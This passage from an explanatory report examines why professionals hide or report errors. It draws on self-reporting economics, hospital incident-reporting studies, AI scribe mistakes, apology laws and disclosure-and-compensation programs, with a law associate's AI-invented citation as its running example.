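The firm has somewhat better reasons than the associate to want the report, since its other staff probably use the same tool, but it also has its own liability to consider. Arlen and Kraakman (*New York University Law Review*, 1997) discuss making firms liable for the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the harm is 2 and the firm is caught one time in five, it pays 10 each time it is caught, or an average of 2 per error. But a firm that looks for its own errors makes them easier to detect. If the penalty stays at 10, the firm will then pay more than the harm on average,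 so it may prefer not to have the associate's report on file.

Angelucci and Han note that corporate self-reporting schemes often protect the employees involved as well. Schemes for employees' own reports are rare and have no systematic way of determining what the firm then owes. The associate may therefore not know how much trouble a report would cause the firm.

### Conscience, loyalty and shame

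Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), in *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, tested a version of this choice on 115 people at the University of Queensland, mostly undergraduates. Over 30 rounds, participants ran an imaginary business and decided how much to spend on preventing accidents. In the last 20 rounds, they could report an accident and pay a $12 fine, or say nothing and face a 50% chance of being inspected and fined $15, so silence cost $7.50 on average. The computer picked the accidents and inspections at random, and participants received their earnings from one round.

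Participants who cared only about money should have stayed silent every time, unless they were extremely cautious. Participants reported 15% of accidents overall, while 47% of participants never reported one and only 4% always did. The cost comparison therefore predicted most decisions correctly.

The researchers also varied how they asked. Participants who could volunteer a report disclosed 10% of their accidents, while those who had to state after each accident whether they had had one disclosed 20%, even though the fines were identical. Many people seem more willing to keep quiet than to tell a direct lie. Freelancers behave similarly when they use AI. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), the most common practice, followed by 39%, was to disclose AI use only if the client asked, while just 7% said they would not disclose it at all. A partner who routinely asks whether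 any errors have turned up since a memo went out might learn more than one who waits to be told.

Before the main experiment, the participants solved puzzles and paid themselves from an envelope of coins, having been told that nobody would check until they had left. Two-thirds took only what they had earned, giving up $10 or more. When reporting was voluntary, even this honest group reported only 13% of its accidents. People who would not steal from their firm may still keep quiet about an error. The accidents harmed nobody, though, while the associate has a client who may act on the memo.

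If guilt makes silence worse by an amount *g*, a person reports when *s* + *r* + *c* < *pS* + *g*. With the original numbers, the associate reports only if *g* is above 3.5. If the firm removes the formal sanction, *g* only has to be above 0.5. An amnesty that fails with a purely selfish associate can therefore work with one who feels slightly guilty.

Conscience may count for less if the associate thinks a report would change nothing. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, draw on research showing that employees withhold bad news when speaking up seems risky or futile. The basic inequality already includes the risk in *r*, but it has no term for futility. An associate who has seen three earlier reports about the tool go unanswered in a shared inbox has less reason to send a fourth, even if the firm punishes nobody.

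Loyalty to the client may push the associate to report the error, but loyalty to the partner may push the other way, because the partner approved the memo without checking the source and would be exposed too. Workers in *The Fabricated Front* often hid their use of AI from managers while discussing it openly with peers. Junior doctors admitted to fellow residents weaknesses that they hid from senior physicians. If professionals share news of AI errors in the same way, everyone at the associate's level may know that the tool invents sources before anyone with the authority to replace it does.

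Shame makes a quiet correction especially attractive. In *Honest Lies*, participants predicted die rolls, then reported the results themselves and were paid for accurate predictions. They could have earned more by slanting their predictions to suit the results they planned to report. Most did not, although they clearly lied about the rolls, and 95% gave up some money to appear honest. An associate who corrects a memo and sends it to the client as an "updated version" also looks conscientious. The better memo eases the associate's guilt, and nobody learns why it changed. Li and Zhao cite research on front-line staff who similarly work around a fault to get the job done and leave its cause in place.

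Managers can then mistake silence for reliability. By Li and Zhao's formula, a firm that has seen no new kind of failure in 300 consecutive cases could be 95% confident that the chance of one in the next case is below about 1%. But this holds only if staff report the failures they see. If they have stopped reporting them, the same quiet record is what Li and Zhao call "silence-induced false stability".

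### Errors that nobody looks for

All these comparisons assume that the associate knows about the error. Pfaff and Sanchirico studied the earlier decision of whether to look for problems. Their example is the Coors Brewing Company, which conducted a costly environmental review and discovered that beer spilled during brewing was producing illegal emissions. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure of violations that the state would otherwise never have known about.

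Searching for a problem can leave documents and witnesses that make it easier for others to find. In one of Pfaff and Sanchirico's numerical examples, a regulator catches 30% of firms that have investigated themselves and 15% of those that have not. If it sets the fine so that a firm that investigated pays for the full harm on average, a firm that never investigated pays for only half. Lowering the fine for disclosure helps only firms that have already investigated, because the others have nothing to disclose. Firms might also report minor problems to draw attention away from serious ones.

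The associate was in the same position before looking up the source. Suppose that a professional who never knew about an error loses 6 if someone else finds it, rather than the 10 for hiding it. At a 20% chance of detection, the average loss is 1.2 for ignorance and 2 for knowing silence. Under the most lenient regime in the table, where reporting means a loss of 1, finding an error and reporting it saves 0.2 compared with ignorance. If 2% of memos contain an error, the average saving is 0.004 per memo, and looking up even one source takes more effort than that is worth. So a regime that makes reporting worthwhile for people who happen to find an error gives them almost no reason to look for one.

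Leniency may also affect how much care people take. When Friesen and Gangadharan introduced self-reporting, participants chose the cheapest option, which made an accident certain, 33% of the time, up from 23%. The fines gave them no reason to choose it. The self-reporting rounds always came last, so participants may instead have grown careless as the experiment went on.

One of Pfaff and Sanchirico's solutions is to charge extra for a harm that the offender would have fixed if they had looked for it. The surcharge falls only on those who did not look, because those who did would already have fixed the problem. The regulator has to know which harms are cheap enough to fix, which is often difficult. This is fairly easy for invented sources, since almost any associate who finds one before sending a memo will remove it. It is harder for a questionable judgment made by AI, because an associate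 might have checked it carefully and still left it in.

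## What did medicine learn about why clinicians hide errors?

Hospitals have spent decades trying to get staff to report mistakes. Reviewers can also read a patient's chart, work out what went wrong and check whether anyone reported it, a comparison that surveys of office workers do not allow.

### Why better-run units recorded more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, expected hospital units with good leadership to have fewer medication errors. The study covered eight units picked at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. A questionnaire also asked 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists to rate their unit and its nurse manager, and 159 responded.

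The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, counting those that harmed a patient and those that could have. The units that staff rated most highly tended to have the most errors. The error rate correlated at 0.74 with the nurse manager's coaching, 0.74 with the quality of relationships in the unit and 0.76 with how well staff thought the unit performed. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings of the units matched exactly.

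Edmondson thought the staff of good managers were probably more willing to let others see their mistakes, rather than making more of them. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but at only 0.31 with errors that also showed up in the charts. Harmful drug reactions that involved no mistake were unrelated to how staff rated the unit, so the higher error rates probably weren't just due to patients who reacted badly to drugs. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the questionnaires, visited each unit and ranked all eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates except in one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

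With only eight units, the 0.55 correlation between the direct measure of willingness to report and the error rate could be chance, and so could the gap between 0.79 and 0.31. Edmondson also acknowledged that the study could not separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected.

Suppose one hospital unit makes 20 errors and records 80% of them, while another makes 40 and records 10%. The first unit has 16 recorded errors and the second has 4. A director who rewards low numbers will praise the second unit, which is more dangerous, and the first unit's staff will learn to report less. A law firm that compares its departments by the number of AI errors they report would make the same mistake.

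Later researchers built on this work to study psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes without being punished or humiliated. People who feel safer do not always file more reports. In *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems*, Jung and colleagues (2023) surveyed 89 staff in a radiation oncology department and matched their answers to the reports they had filed under their own names. Senior physicians felt safest, scoring 5.68 out of 7, but filed the fewest reports. Therapists felt least safe, scoring 3.56, and filed an average of 1.35 reports each in a year.

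In interviews, staff low in the hierarchy said that the online form let them raise problems they would not have raised face to face. Physicians said they talked to the person concerned. One described telling the chief therapist, "Hey, this happened. Let's prevent it from happening again." Such a conversation may well fix the problem in one department, but it leaves no record for anyone else. Therapists may also file more reports because they see more problems, and the researchers had to leave out 74 anonymous reports, over a third of the year's total. Still, the study suggests that a written channel can partly make up for a lack of psychological safety, and that people who already feel safe may need a different reason to use it.

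### How much harm goes unreported

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much harm hospitals fail to record. For its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, nurses and doctors reviewed the records of 780 patients discharged from hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. The reviewers found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether staff had filed an incident report on each event, and 189 hospitals answered for 293 of them.

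Staff had reported 40 of the events, or 14%. They did no better with the most serious events, reporting 2 of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability.

Hospital administrators said that for 62% of all the events, staff probably had not seen anything to report, often because no error was apparent or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that kind. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would report them. Training seemed to matter a great deal. Staff had reported every fall, which hospitals teach them to do, but only 1 of 17 catheter problems. None of the 34 hospitals the inspector general interviewed kept a list of what staff had to report.

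If the administrators were right, most failures to report came from people who did not think they were hiding anything. But the administrators were explaining other people's behavior about two years later, and a nurse who hid an error out of fear would probably not have told them. Some of the harm was also unavoidable, so the 86% that went unreported is not a rate of hidden errors.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals responded in 2023 to questions about 266 harm events. Their surveillance systems had missed 49% of the events and captured 35%. The inspector general could not tell whether the other 16% had been captured.

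The study that found hospitals missed 86% of harm events counted only incident reports. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, which found they missed 49%, also counted events that hospitals found through other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from including methods that don't depend on anyone's willingness to speak up.

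TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons that hospital staff gave for the missed events in the second study:

| Reason | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% |
| Staff could not distinguish it from the patient's illness | 20% |
| Recording such events was not standard practice | 16% |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it | 8% |
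| It happened after the patient went home | 4% |

Nobody seems to have given fear as a reason. The table probably understates how common it is, because a hospital answering a federal inspector has little incentive to say that its staff are afraid of their managers. Even so, while some staff keep quiet about events they know are reportable, many others have come to regard such events as normal.

Reports also led to few changes. The inspector general had enough information on 48 of the reported events to see what the hospital did next. The hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made changes after 11. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events but changed their policies after only 5.

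### What clinicians say stops them

Researchers who ask clinicians directly hear much more about fear. In a 2018 study by the radiologist Bettina Siewert and colleagues, 363 of the 648 staff in a Boston hospital's radiology department answered a survey about speaking up. Half said they always spoke up about safety concerns, 37% did so most of the time, and the remaining 13% did so sometimes, rarely or never (Kuzma, 2018, *Study Shows Human Factors Discourage Radiology Staff from Reporting Safety Events*).

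*Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) reviews 16 studies with a total of 3,782 nurses. Half of the studies are from Iran, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 studies from England's National Health Service (NHS).

| Barrier | Radiology staff (Kuzma) | Nurses (Smit and Peddle) | NHS staff (Louch and colleagues) |
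|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and blame | 67% were reluctant to challenge authority, and 53% feared disrespect | 68% in one study saw a culture of blame | Many clinicians in one study feared repercussions |
| Doubt about what counts | 69% were unsure that what they saw qualified | 47% in a Jordanian study were not confident about what a medication error is | 23% in one study were confident that they knew how reporting works |
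| Lack of time | Not among the barriers listed | Complicated paperwork put some off | The biggest barrier in one set of focus groups |
| No response | 52% felt that nobody listened | Some expected no improvement to follow | 28% of those who had filed a report got feedback |

The percentages come from different questions, so they can't be added or ranked across columns. But they show that fear is one of several barriers, and that a promise not to punish anyone would leave the others in place. In the associate's decision, blame raises the sanction *s* and the reputational damage *r*, while paperwork raises the effort *c*. Lack of feedback makes reporting seem futile. Someone who doubts that an event counts may never weigh these factors.

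Clinicians mostly fear how other people at work will react. The nurses worried about discipline, their jobs and legal action, but also about losing their colleagues' respect. How often colleagues blame each other varies widely from place to place. In one study, 53% of nurses said coworkers had blamed them when an error occurred, while in another only 25% said that colleagues blamed those who made errors. Blame can also become less common over time. Ambulance staff in England told researchers that it had once been pervasive and that they now largely felt supported when they reported something.

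Clinicians who are unsure what counts as a reportable error tend to leave small errors unreported. In one of the nursing studies, 52% of respondents thought a medication error had to be serious before they needed to report it. Some nurses saw near misses as a routine part of the job rather than as errors. In an Ethiopian study, 43% of respondents did not know where to find the reporting form or how to submit it.

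Clinicians lack time to report errors partly because of how reporting forms are designed. Staff at an English mental health trust complained that the incident form made them copy out information that was already in other systems. They also thought they should complete it straight away, while details were fresh, but that is when a patient may need them most.

A lack of feedback does harm after someone has made the effort to report. In a survey of 267 staff at five English hospitals, 33% had never reported an incident. Among those who had, only a third thought the main problem had been solved, and 60% had seen similar incidents happen again.

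Clinicians' predictions about whether they would hide an error are a poor guide to their behavior. In one of the nursing studies, 84% said they would not hide an error to protect themselves. In another, about seven in ten of the nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it. These were different groups of nurses, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any survey that asks professionals whether they would admit an AI error.

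Errors of judgment are particularly hard to bring to light. Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025) explain in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* that people often still attribute a wrong diagnosis to the doctor's skill or intellect, so reporting one feels like admitting a lack of ability. They cite a hospital medicine service that got more reports of suspected diagnostic errors by sending doctors reminders, scheduling time for them to reflect on their cases and giving them monthly progress reports. The program seems to have worked mainly by giving doctors time to look for errors and keeping their attention on the task. A firm could copy it by setting aside half an hour a month for associates to review memos they wrote with AI.

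### What doctors tell patients

According to TechTarget, the hospitals in the inspector general's second study had told patients about only around a third of the harm events.

Gallagher and colleagues surveyed 2,637 American and Canadian physicians for *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (2006). Nearly all (98%) endorsed disclosing serious errors to patients, but 74% thought it would be very difficult, and 58% had disclosed a serious error themselves. Attitudes were similar in the two countries despite their different malpractice environments, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit does not fully explain why doctors stay silent.

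The companion paper, *Choosing Your Words Carefully*, examined what doctors mean by disclosure. Each physician read about a serious error and chose what to tell the patient from a range of statements. Only 42% would say explicitly that there had been an error, and 56% would mention the harm but not the error. A patient told only about the harm may assume that it was bad luck.

The researchers also varied how easily the patient could have noticed the error. When it was fairly obvious, 51% of physicians would have mentioned it explicitly, compared with 32% when the patient was unlikely to find out unless told. The harm was serious in both cases, so the chance of detection appears to affect how physicians word a disclosure as well as whether they make one. Specialty made a larger difference, with 58% of physicians in medical specialties saying they would have mentioned the error, compared with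 19% of surgeons.

The doctors were responding to hypothetical cases, and might say less to a real patient. The errors were also their own, with no AI tool involved. But their preferred wording is close to the associate's "updated version" of the memo, which also leaves out the mistake.

### Do clinicians report errors made by AI?

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Scribes regularly make errors, and because doctors are supposed to check the draft before signing it, they can notice and correct an error without ever mentioning it.

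Doctors do notice errors made by AI tools. *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026) surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using ambient AI. Some 44% found errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. Just over half (52%) considered the errors insignificant or minor, with no effect on patient care.

A careful doctor should correct a draft before signing it, which turns the error into a near miss. But a hospital that wants to know how well its AI scribe works may never learn of the correction. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026) collected accounts that self-identified clinicians had posted on Reddit. One reported having to go through entire notes because the scribe confused male and female patients. The researchers did not verify these accounts, and the same clinicians may also have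 told their employers. Still, it is telling that researchers now look for such failures on a public forum, among other places.

An ordinary incident form is badly suited to errors this frequent. If a doctor uses a scribe for 25 appointments a day and finds a mistake in a fifth of the notes, that makes five reports. At five minutes each, they would take 25 minutes a day, and hardly anyone would file them all. Physicians rated few notes even in a project designed to collect ratings. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and evaluated 356 of them (4.7%) with a questionnaire developed for the purpose.

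The same project also used vendor data to look at how much of each draft the physicians edited. This data is promising because physicians don't have to do extra work or confess anything to produce it. A hospital that kept both the draft and the signed note could see every change, though someone would have to separate corrected mistakes from changes of style.

Edits can't reveal the errors that doctors miss. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research center at the American hospital group MedStar Health, describes simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages with the help of an AI draft. When the draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it. Sorin and Klang point out in *AI Scribe Safety* (2026) that a mistake can spread once a doctor signs a flawed note, because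 other people and AI tools then copy, summarize and code its contents. By the time anyone notices the mistake, it may be difficult to tell that an AI scribe introduced it.

Official reporting systems contain very little about errors involving AI. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report events whether or not they caused harm, and its database received more than 300,000 reports in 2024. The state's Patient Safety Authority (2025) found very few that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. It warned that the true number could be higher, because staff may not know that a product uses AI or may not mention it in the report.

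Rebecca Jones, the authority's director of data science and research, discusses the same database in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*. The reports that did mention AI more often described it finding a problem, such as a fracture that a radiologist had missed. Jones suggests that clinicians who disregard a poor recommendation from an AI tool may not report it because they expect this when working with AI. If so, clinicians are already getting used to AI errors and not reporting them, as staff in the inspector general's studies did with side effects and catheter infections.

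Another possible reason for the pattern in Pennsylvania is that clinicians may find it easier to write up a radiologist's mistake that AI caught than an AI mistake that a radiologist passed on. The first report describes a human error that ended well, while the second has to describe both the tool's failure and the failure to check it. The counts alone cannot show whether this has affected what clinicians report.

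Some hospitals have started to change their reporting forms. MedStar's system lets staff indicate that AI may have caused a safety problem. Ratwani calls this "a weak solution", because staff often blame something else when AI is at fault. In March 2026, Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, was adding a similar flag and a separate inbox for problems that do not affect safety. Nicoleta Economou, who leads the evaluation of AI at Duke, says there is still no standard way to detect when AI has contributed to an event.

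A flag also records too little for anyone to fix the fault. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) proposes that a report should identify the product and version, its input and output, how the user responded and what happened next. It also recommends including, where possible, the number of times staff used the tool, since 20 errors in 100 notes call for a different response from 20 in 10,000. Few clinicians will type all that into a form after a long shift, but software could fill in most of it, leaving them to explain what was wrong.

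The first hospitals to make AI errors easy to report will probably appear to have the worst AI, just as Edmondson's open units appeared to have the most careless nurses. They could guard against this by using the inspector general's method. Reviewers would check a random sample of signed notes against recordings of the consultations, where patients have agreed to this, and count how many of the errors staff had reported. If the sample contained 50 errors and staff had reported 7, the hospital would know that staff were reporting about 14% of errors. If reports then doubled but a later sample of the same size contained the same number of errors, the hospital could conclude that staff had become more open and the AI scribe had not become worse.

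## Do apology laws and compensation programs bring errors into the open?

Many of the physicians Gallagher and colleagues surveyed would tell a patient about the harm but leave out the error. Defense lawyers and insurers had long advised American doctors not to admit mistakes, because a patient who sues can normally use the admission as evidence. Most states have responded with apology laws, which keep some or all of an apology out of evidence. Some hospitals have set up communication-and-resolution programs, in which they disclose harmful errors, explain them and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit.

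### What an apology law protects

According to *Apology laws and malpractice liability* (Fields, Mello and Kachalia, 2020), 39 states had an apology law by 2020. The District of Columbia also has one. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened". A minority also protect explanations or admissions of fault, such as telling a patient that they received the wrong drug.

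McMichael (2019), in *The Failure of "Sorry"*, compares Virginia's apology law with Georgia's. In Virginia, a doctor's condolences and apologies are inadmissible, but a "statement of fault" is not protected. If a doctor there says "I'm so sorry, I misread your scan," only the words "I'm so sorry" are protected. Georgia also protects admissions of a mistake or error. Legal scholars disagree on how to classify the less clearly worded laws, and their counts of states that protect admissions range from five to eight.

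British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 is broader than either. It covers civil disputes generally, protects an apology whether or not it admits fault, and prevents an insurer from withdrawing coverage because the insured person apologized. An associate in Vancouver who apologized to a client for a bad memo would have some protection, although the client could still use the memo itself as evidence. Few associates in the United States would be protected, because only about a third of the state laws extend beyond health care, and some of those mainly cover accidents.

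State legislators mostly hoped that apologies would reduce lawsuits, and there was some evidence for this. McMichael cites a survey of families who had filed malpractice claims, in which 24% said they filed after realizing that the physician had not been completely honest. The same share said they needed money to care for the injury. In another study, about 30% of respondents said they might not have sued if they had received a full explanation and apology.

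According to *Why do apology laws fail* (2021), legislators expected that doctors would apologize more often if the law protected them, and that patients would then be readier to settle. If doctors don't know about the law or don't trust it, they won't apologize more often and nothing changes. If the apologies tell patients about errors they had not suspected, those patients may not be readier to settle.

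### What happened to lawsuits and payouts

The most detailed evidence comes from *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019), which uses a national malpractice insurer's records on about 9,000 physicians over eight years. The insurer covered about 90% of American physicians in one specialty, which is unnamed because of confidentiality terms. The records include claims that ended without payment, which the main public database leaves out.

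For surgeons, apology laws did not substantially change the number of claims, the share that went to court or the average payout. A summary of the study on Newswise reports that physicians in the same specialty who did not operate also faced no change in the number of claims, but each claim was 46% more likely to become a lawsuit. Payouts to their patients more than doubled. According to Relias Media's *Study: Apology Laws Don't Reduce Malpractice Claims*, three-quarters of the physicians were surgeons, so the large effects on non-surgeons come from roughly 2,250 people.

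Earlier research was more encouraging. In *What's an Apology Worth?*, Ho and Liu (2011) used a federal database of 234,826 malpractice payments for events between 1991 and 2009. They compared states that had passed an apology law with states that had not, before and after the change, controlling for other malpractice reforms. The average payment fell by $32,342, or 12.8%. The reductions were largest in obstetrics and anesthesia.

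In a companion study, which McMichael summarizes, Ho and Liu found that cases involving major permanent injuries were 19% more likely to be resolved in a given year once a law was in effect. The number of paid claims rose by about 15% at first. They concluded that the long-run effect on the number of claims was zero or possibly negative, because a case that settles sooner adds to this year's total and reduces a later year's.

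The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Over half of all malpractice claims end with no payment, and Ho and Liu had no data on those. So a law might lead to more lawsuits while also helping the paid cases settle faster. Ho and Liu also looked at every specialty and combined all types of apology law, while McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi focused on one specialty and on laws that protect only sympathy. But a 12.8% fall in payments and a doubling of payments are far apart, and applying either figure to a new profession would be unwise.

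Later work by McMichael supports the more pessimistic view. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2021) examined 19 years of malpractice insurance premiums in three specialties and found that apology laws raised premiums by 10% to 16%, or about $5,000 a year for general surgeons, $1,700 for internists and $7,200 for obstetricians. *The Failure of "Sorry"*, McMichael's study of more than 1.6 million hospital stays by heart attack patients, found that doctors' choice of treatment did not change under the laws and that patients stayed in the hospital longer. If the laws had made doctors less afraid of lawsuits, doctors might have ordered fewer unnecessary procedures to protect themselves.

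### Did the apologies reveal errors that patients had not seen?

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi think the difference between surgeons and other physicians comes from what patients already know. A patient who learns that a surgeon left a sponge inside them knows someone made a mistake, but one whose illness gets worse may not know whether a doctor overlooked a symptom or the disease simply progressed. For the second patient, an apology could be the first sign that anything went wrong. The patient can't quote it in court, but as McMichael told Vanderbilt University (2017), "knowing something went wrong, they can look for other evidence".

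Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose a successful claim costs $200,000, and 60% of patients who discover an error on their own make one. Of the patients who hear about the error from their doctor, only 30% do, because the apology calms the others who would have claimed.

| Error | Chance that the patient finds out alone | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of apologizing |
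|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge left in the body | 90% | $108,000 | $60,000 |
| Overlooked symptom | 10% | $12,000 | $60,000 |

In both rows, an apology halves the share of informed patients who claim. Apologizing saves the surgeon money, but it costs the doctor who overlooked a symptom five times as much as silence, because it informs many patients who would never have found out. With these numbers, apologizing is cheaper only when the patient has more than a 50% chance of discovering the error anyway. An apology law might make claims harder to prove and reduce the share of patients who claim after an apology from 30% to 20%. Apologizing for the overlooked symptom would then cost $40,000, still more than three times the cost of silence. The two options would cost the same only if the share fell to 6%.

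At least one other explanation also fits the contrast between surgeons and non-surgeons. Apology laws may have had no effect on surgeons because surgeons still didn't apologize. In Gallagher and colleagues' survey, surgeons were much less likely than physicians in medical specialties to say they would mention an error. Neither Ho and Liu nor McMichael and his coauthors could rule out this explanation, because they had no data on whether any doctor apologized.

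If apologies were revealing hidden errors, the number of claims against non-surgeons should also have risen, since some patients who previously knew nothing would now make one. It didn't. Apologies may have dissuaded some patients with minor complaints while alerting others to serious errors, leaving the total the same but making the average claim larger and more likely to reach court. That would explain all the results, but only if the two effects cancelled out almost exactly.

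A law that protects admissions should reveal more than one that protects only sympathy. *Sorry is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2016), an early draft of the insurer study, compared the two. Laws that protected only sympathy raised a non-surgeon's chance of facing a lawsuit by 50%, and laws that also protected admissions raised it by 75%. These results fit the explanation, but very few states protected admissions, and more claims in those states ended with the patient receiving nothing. If doctors were mainly revealing malpractice, more of the patients should have won something.

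Two other results suggest that the explanation is at least incomplete. Ho and Liu found that payments for failure to diagnose, a typical example of an error patients can't see, fell by more than payments for most other kinds of malpractice. They measured the size of payments, though, so many new, smaller claims could also have lowered the average. McMichael later found higher premiums for general surgeons, whose errors are supposed to be obvious already.

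Bad apologies may be part of the explanation. The insurer study suggested that patients may find an apology insincere and become angrier, according to a law firm's note on it (BLG, 2019). Apology laws could encourage this, because most protect a doctor who says "sorry" but not one who explains what happened. A patient who hears only "sorry" is alerted to a problem but doesn't learn what happened. Some critics also argue that an apology means less when the person making it has nothing to lose.

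Apology laws probably backfired for non-surgeons partly because apologies revealed hidden errors, but the evidence doesn't establish how much of the effect this explains. None of this research measured whether doctors became more open, which matters more for the associate. The insurer's records did include "incidents", mistakes that physicians had reported to the insurer before any patient asked for money, but McMichael and his coauthors left these out because reporting them was voluntary. A study of openness could check whether these self-reports became more common after a state passed an apology law.

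### How a communication-and-resolution program works

Apology laws leave each doctor to decide whether to speak, what to say and how to deal with the consequences. In a communication-and-resolution program, the hospital takes over much of this. The details vary, but descriptions of the University of Illinois program and its successors in Relias Media's *Positive results coming from apology followed by quick settlements* and Comstock's *An Alternative to 'Deny and Defend'?* suggest the following sequence:

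1. A member of staff reports an incident that harmed a patient or could have done so.
2. The hospital promptly tells the patient and family what it knows so far, and stops sending them bills while the case is open.
3. It investigates, and keeps the family informed of what it finds.
4. If the care was at fault, the hospital apologizes, waives its fees and negotiates compensation with the patient and the patient's lawyer.
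5. It fixes the cause, trains staff and tracks later reports to see whether care has become safer.

If the investigation finds that the care was reasonable, the hospital explains this and does not normally offer compensation. The University of Michigan's health system launched its program in 2001. It committed to paying quickly and fairly when unreasonable care had injured someone, defending care it thought was reasonable, and learning from both kinds of case.

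*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims at Michigan fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. According to McMichael's summary, the average cost of a lawsuit also fell, from just over $400,000 to just over $225,000. The program achieved these reductions without an apology law, which the state did not pass until 2011.

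Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The study compared one health system with its own past, and malpractice claims were also falling across Michigan in the later years. Ho and Liu add that hospitals with such programs may have had managers who were making other reforms at the same time.

Two studies of Massachusetts hospitals found more modest results. Mello and colleagues (2017) followed a program at two academic medical centers and two of their community hospitals from 2013 to 2015. About 91% of the events did not meet the program's criteria for compensation, and the median payment for the rest was $75,000. Only 5% of events led to a claim or lawsuit. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had no program. New claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the four hospitals, other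 outcomes did not clearly change, and none got worse at any of them. The comparison group makes this study better evidence than the Michigan study, and its results suggest that disclosure is roughly affordable but not very profitable.

These studies all measured liability. A hospital could halve its lawsuits by promptly settling claims over errors it already knew about, while its nurses and doctors hid as many errors as before.

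### Did staff report more errors?

The best evidence on reporting comes from the University of Illinois hospital in Chicago, which developed its "Seven Pillars" program in 2006. *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents* (Lambert, Centomani and colleagues, 2016) examined the hospital's records from 2002 to 2014 using an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and checks whether the level or slope shifts afterward. Incident reports nearly doubled. The number of claims fell by half, and legal fees, settlements and the total cost of each claim also fell.

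AHRQ PSNet's *The "Seven Pillars" Response to Patient Safety Incidents* (2018), an American government agency's summary of the study, interprets the increase in incident reports as a sign that staff identified and reported more problems. That is the natural reading given Edmondson's study of hospital units. The increase could also mean that staff made more errors, but if the hospital had become twice as dangerous, we would expect claims to rise rather than halve, unless the program was extremely good at preventing claims.

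The hospital also appears to have acted on the reports it received. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *More hospitals begin to apply lessons from Seven Pillars process*, more than 2,000 incident reports in the first two years led to more than 100 investigations and nearly 200 specific improvements. The hospitals in the federal inspector general's 2012 study, by contrast, seldom changed their policies after a report. The comparison is rough, since the program counted its own improvements and an improvement can be smaller than a change of policy. Still, nurses at the Chicago hospital had more reason than most to expect that reporting an error would lead to change.

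The program produced more than 100 conversations with patients about what had happened, but only 20 full disclosures that inappropriate or unreasonable care had caused harm. Most people who filed a report alerted the hospital to a problem without exposing themselves or a colleague to an admission of fault. An AI reporting scheme could have the same advantage if it collected many reports of minor errors and near misses, most of which would not require a difficult conversation with a client.

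Even so, the study can't establish that disclosure and compensation caused the increase in reports. During the same period, the program also asked staff directly to report incidents, trained them, investigated their reports and fixed problems. Training alone might have increased reporting substantially, as it seems to have done for falls. A hospital that copied only the reporting and training might get most of the extra reports without compensating anyone. The study also covered only one hospital system and had no comparison group.

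Doubling the number of reports may also leave most harm unreported. Lambert and colleagues used the hospital's own records and did not say what share of errors staff were reporting. If staff in Chicago started at the 14% that the inspector general found elsewhere, doubling would bring them to 28%. The number of reports also does not distinguish a nurse who reports their own mistake from one who reports somebody else's.

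Few other researchers have measured reporting. The systematic review *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (2026) examined how hospitals' responses to incidents affect staff, but none of the studies it included had tracked the actual number of incident or near-miss reports over time as a main outcome. Lambert and colleagues' study carries a lot of weight mostly because there are so few others to compare it with.

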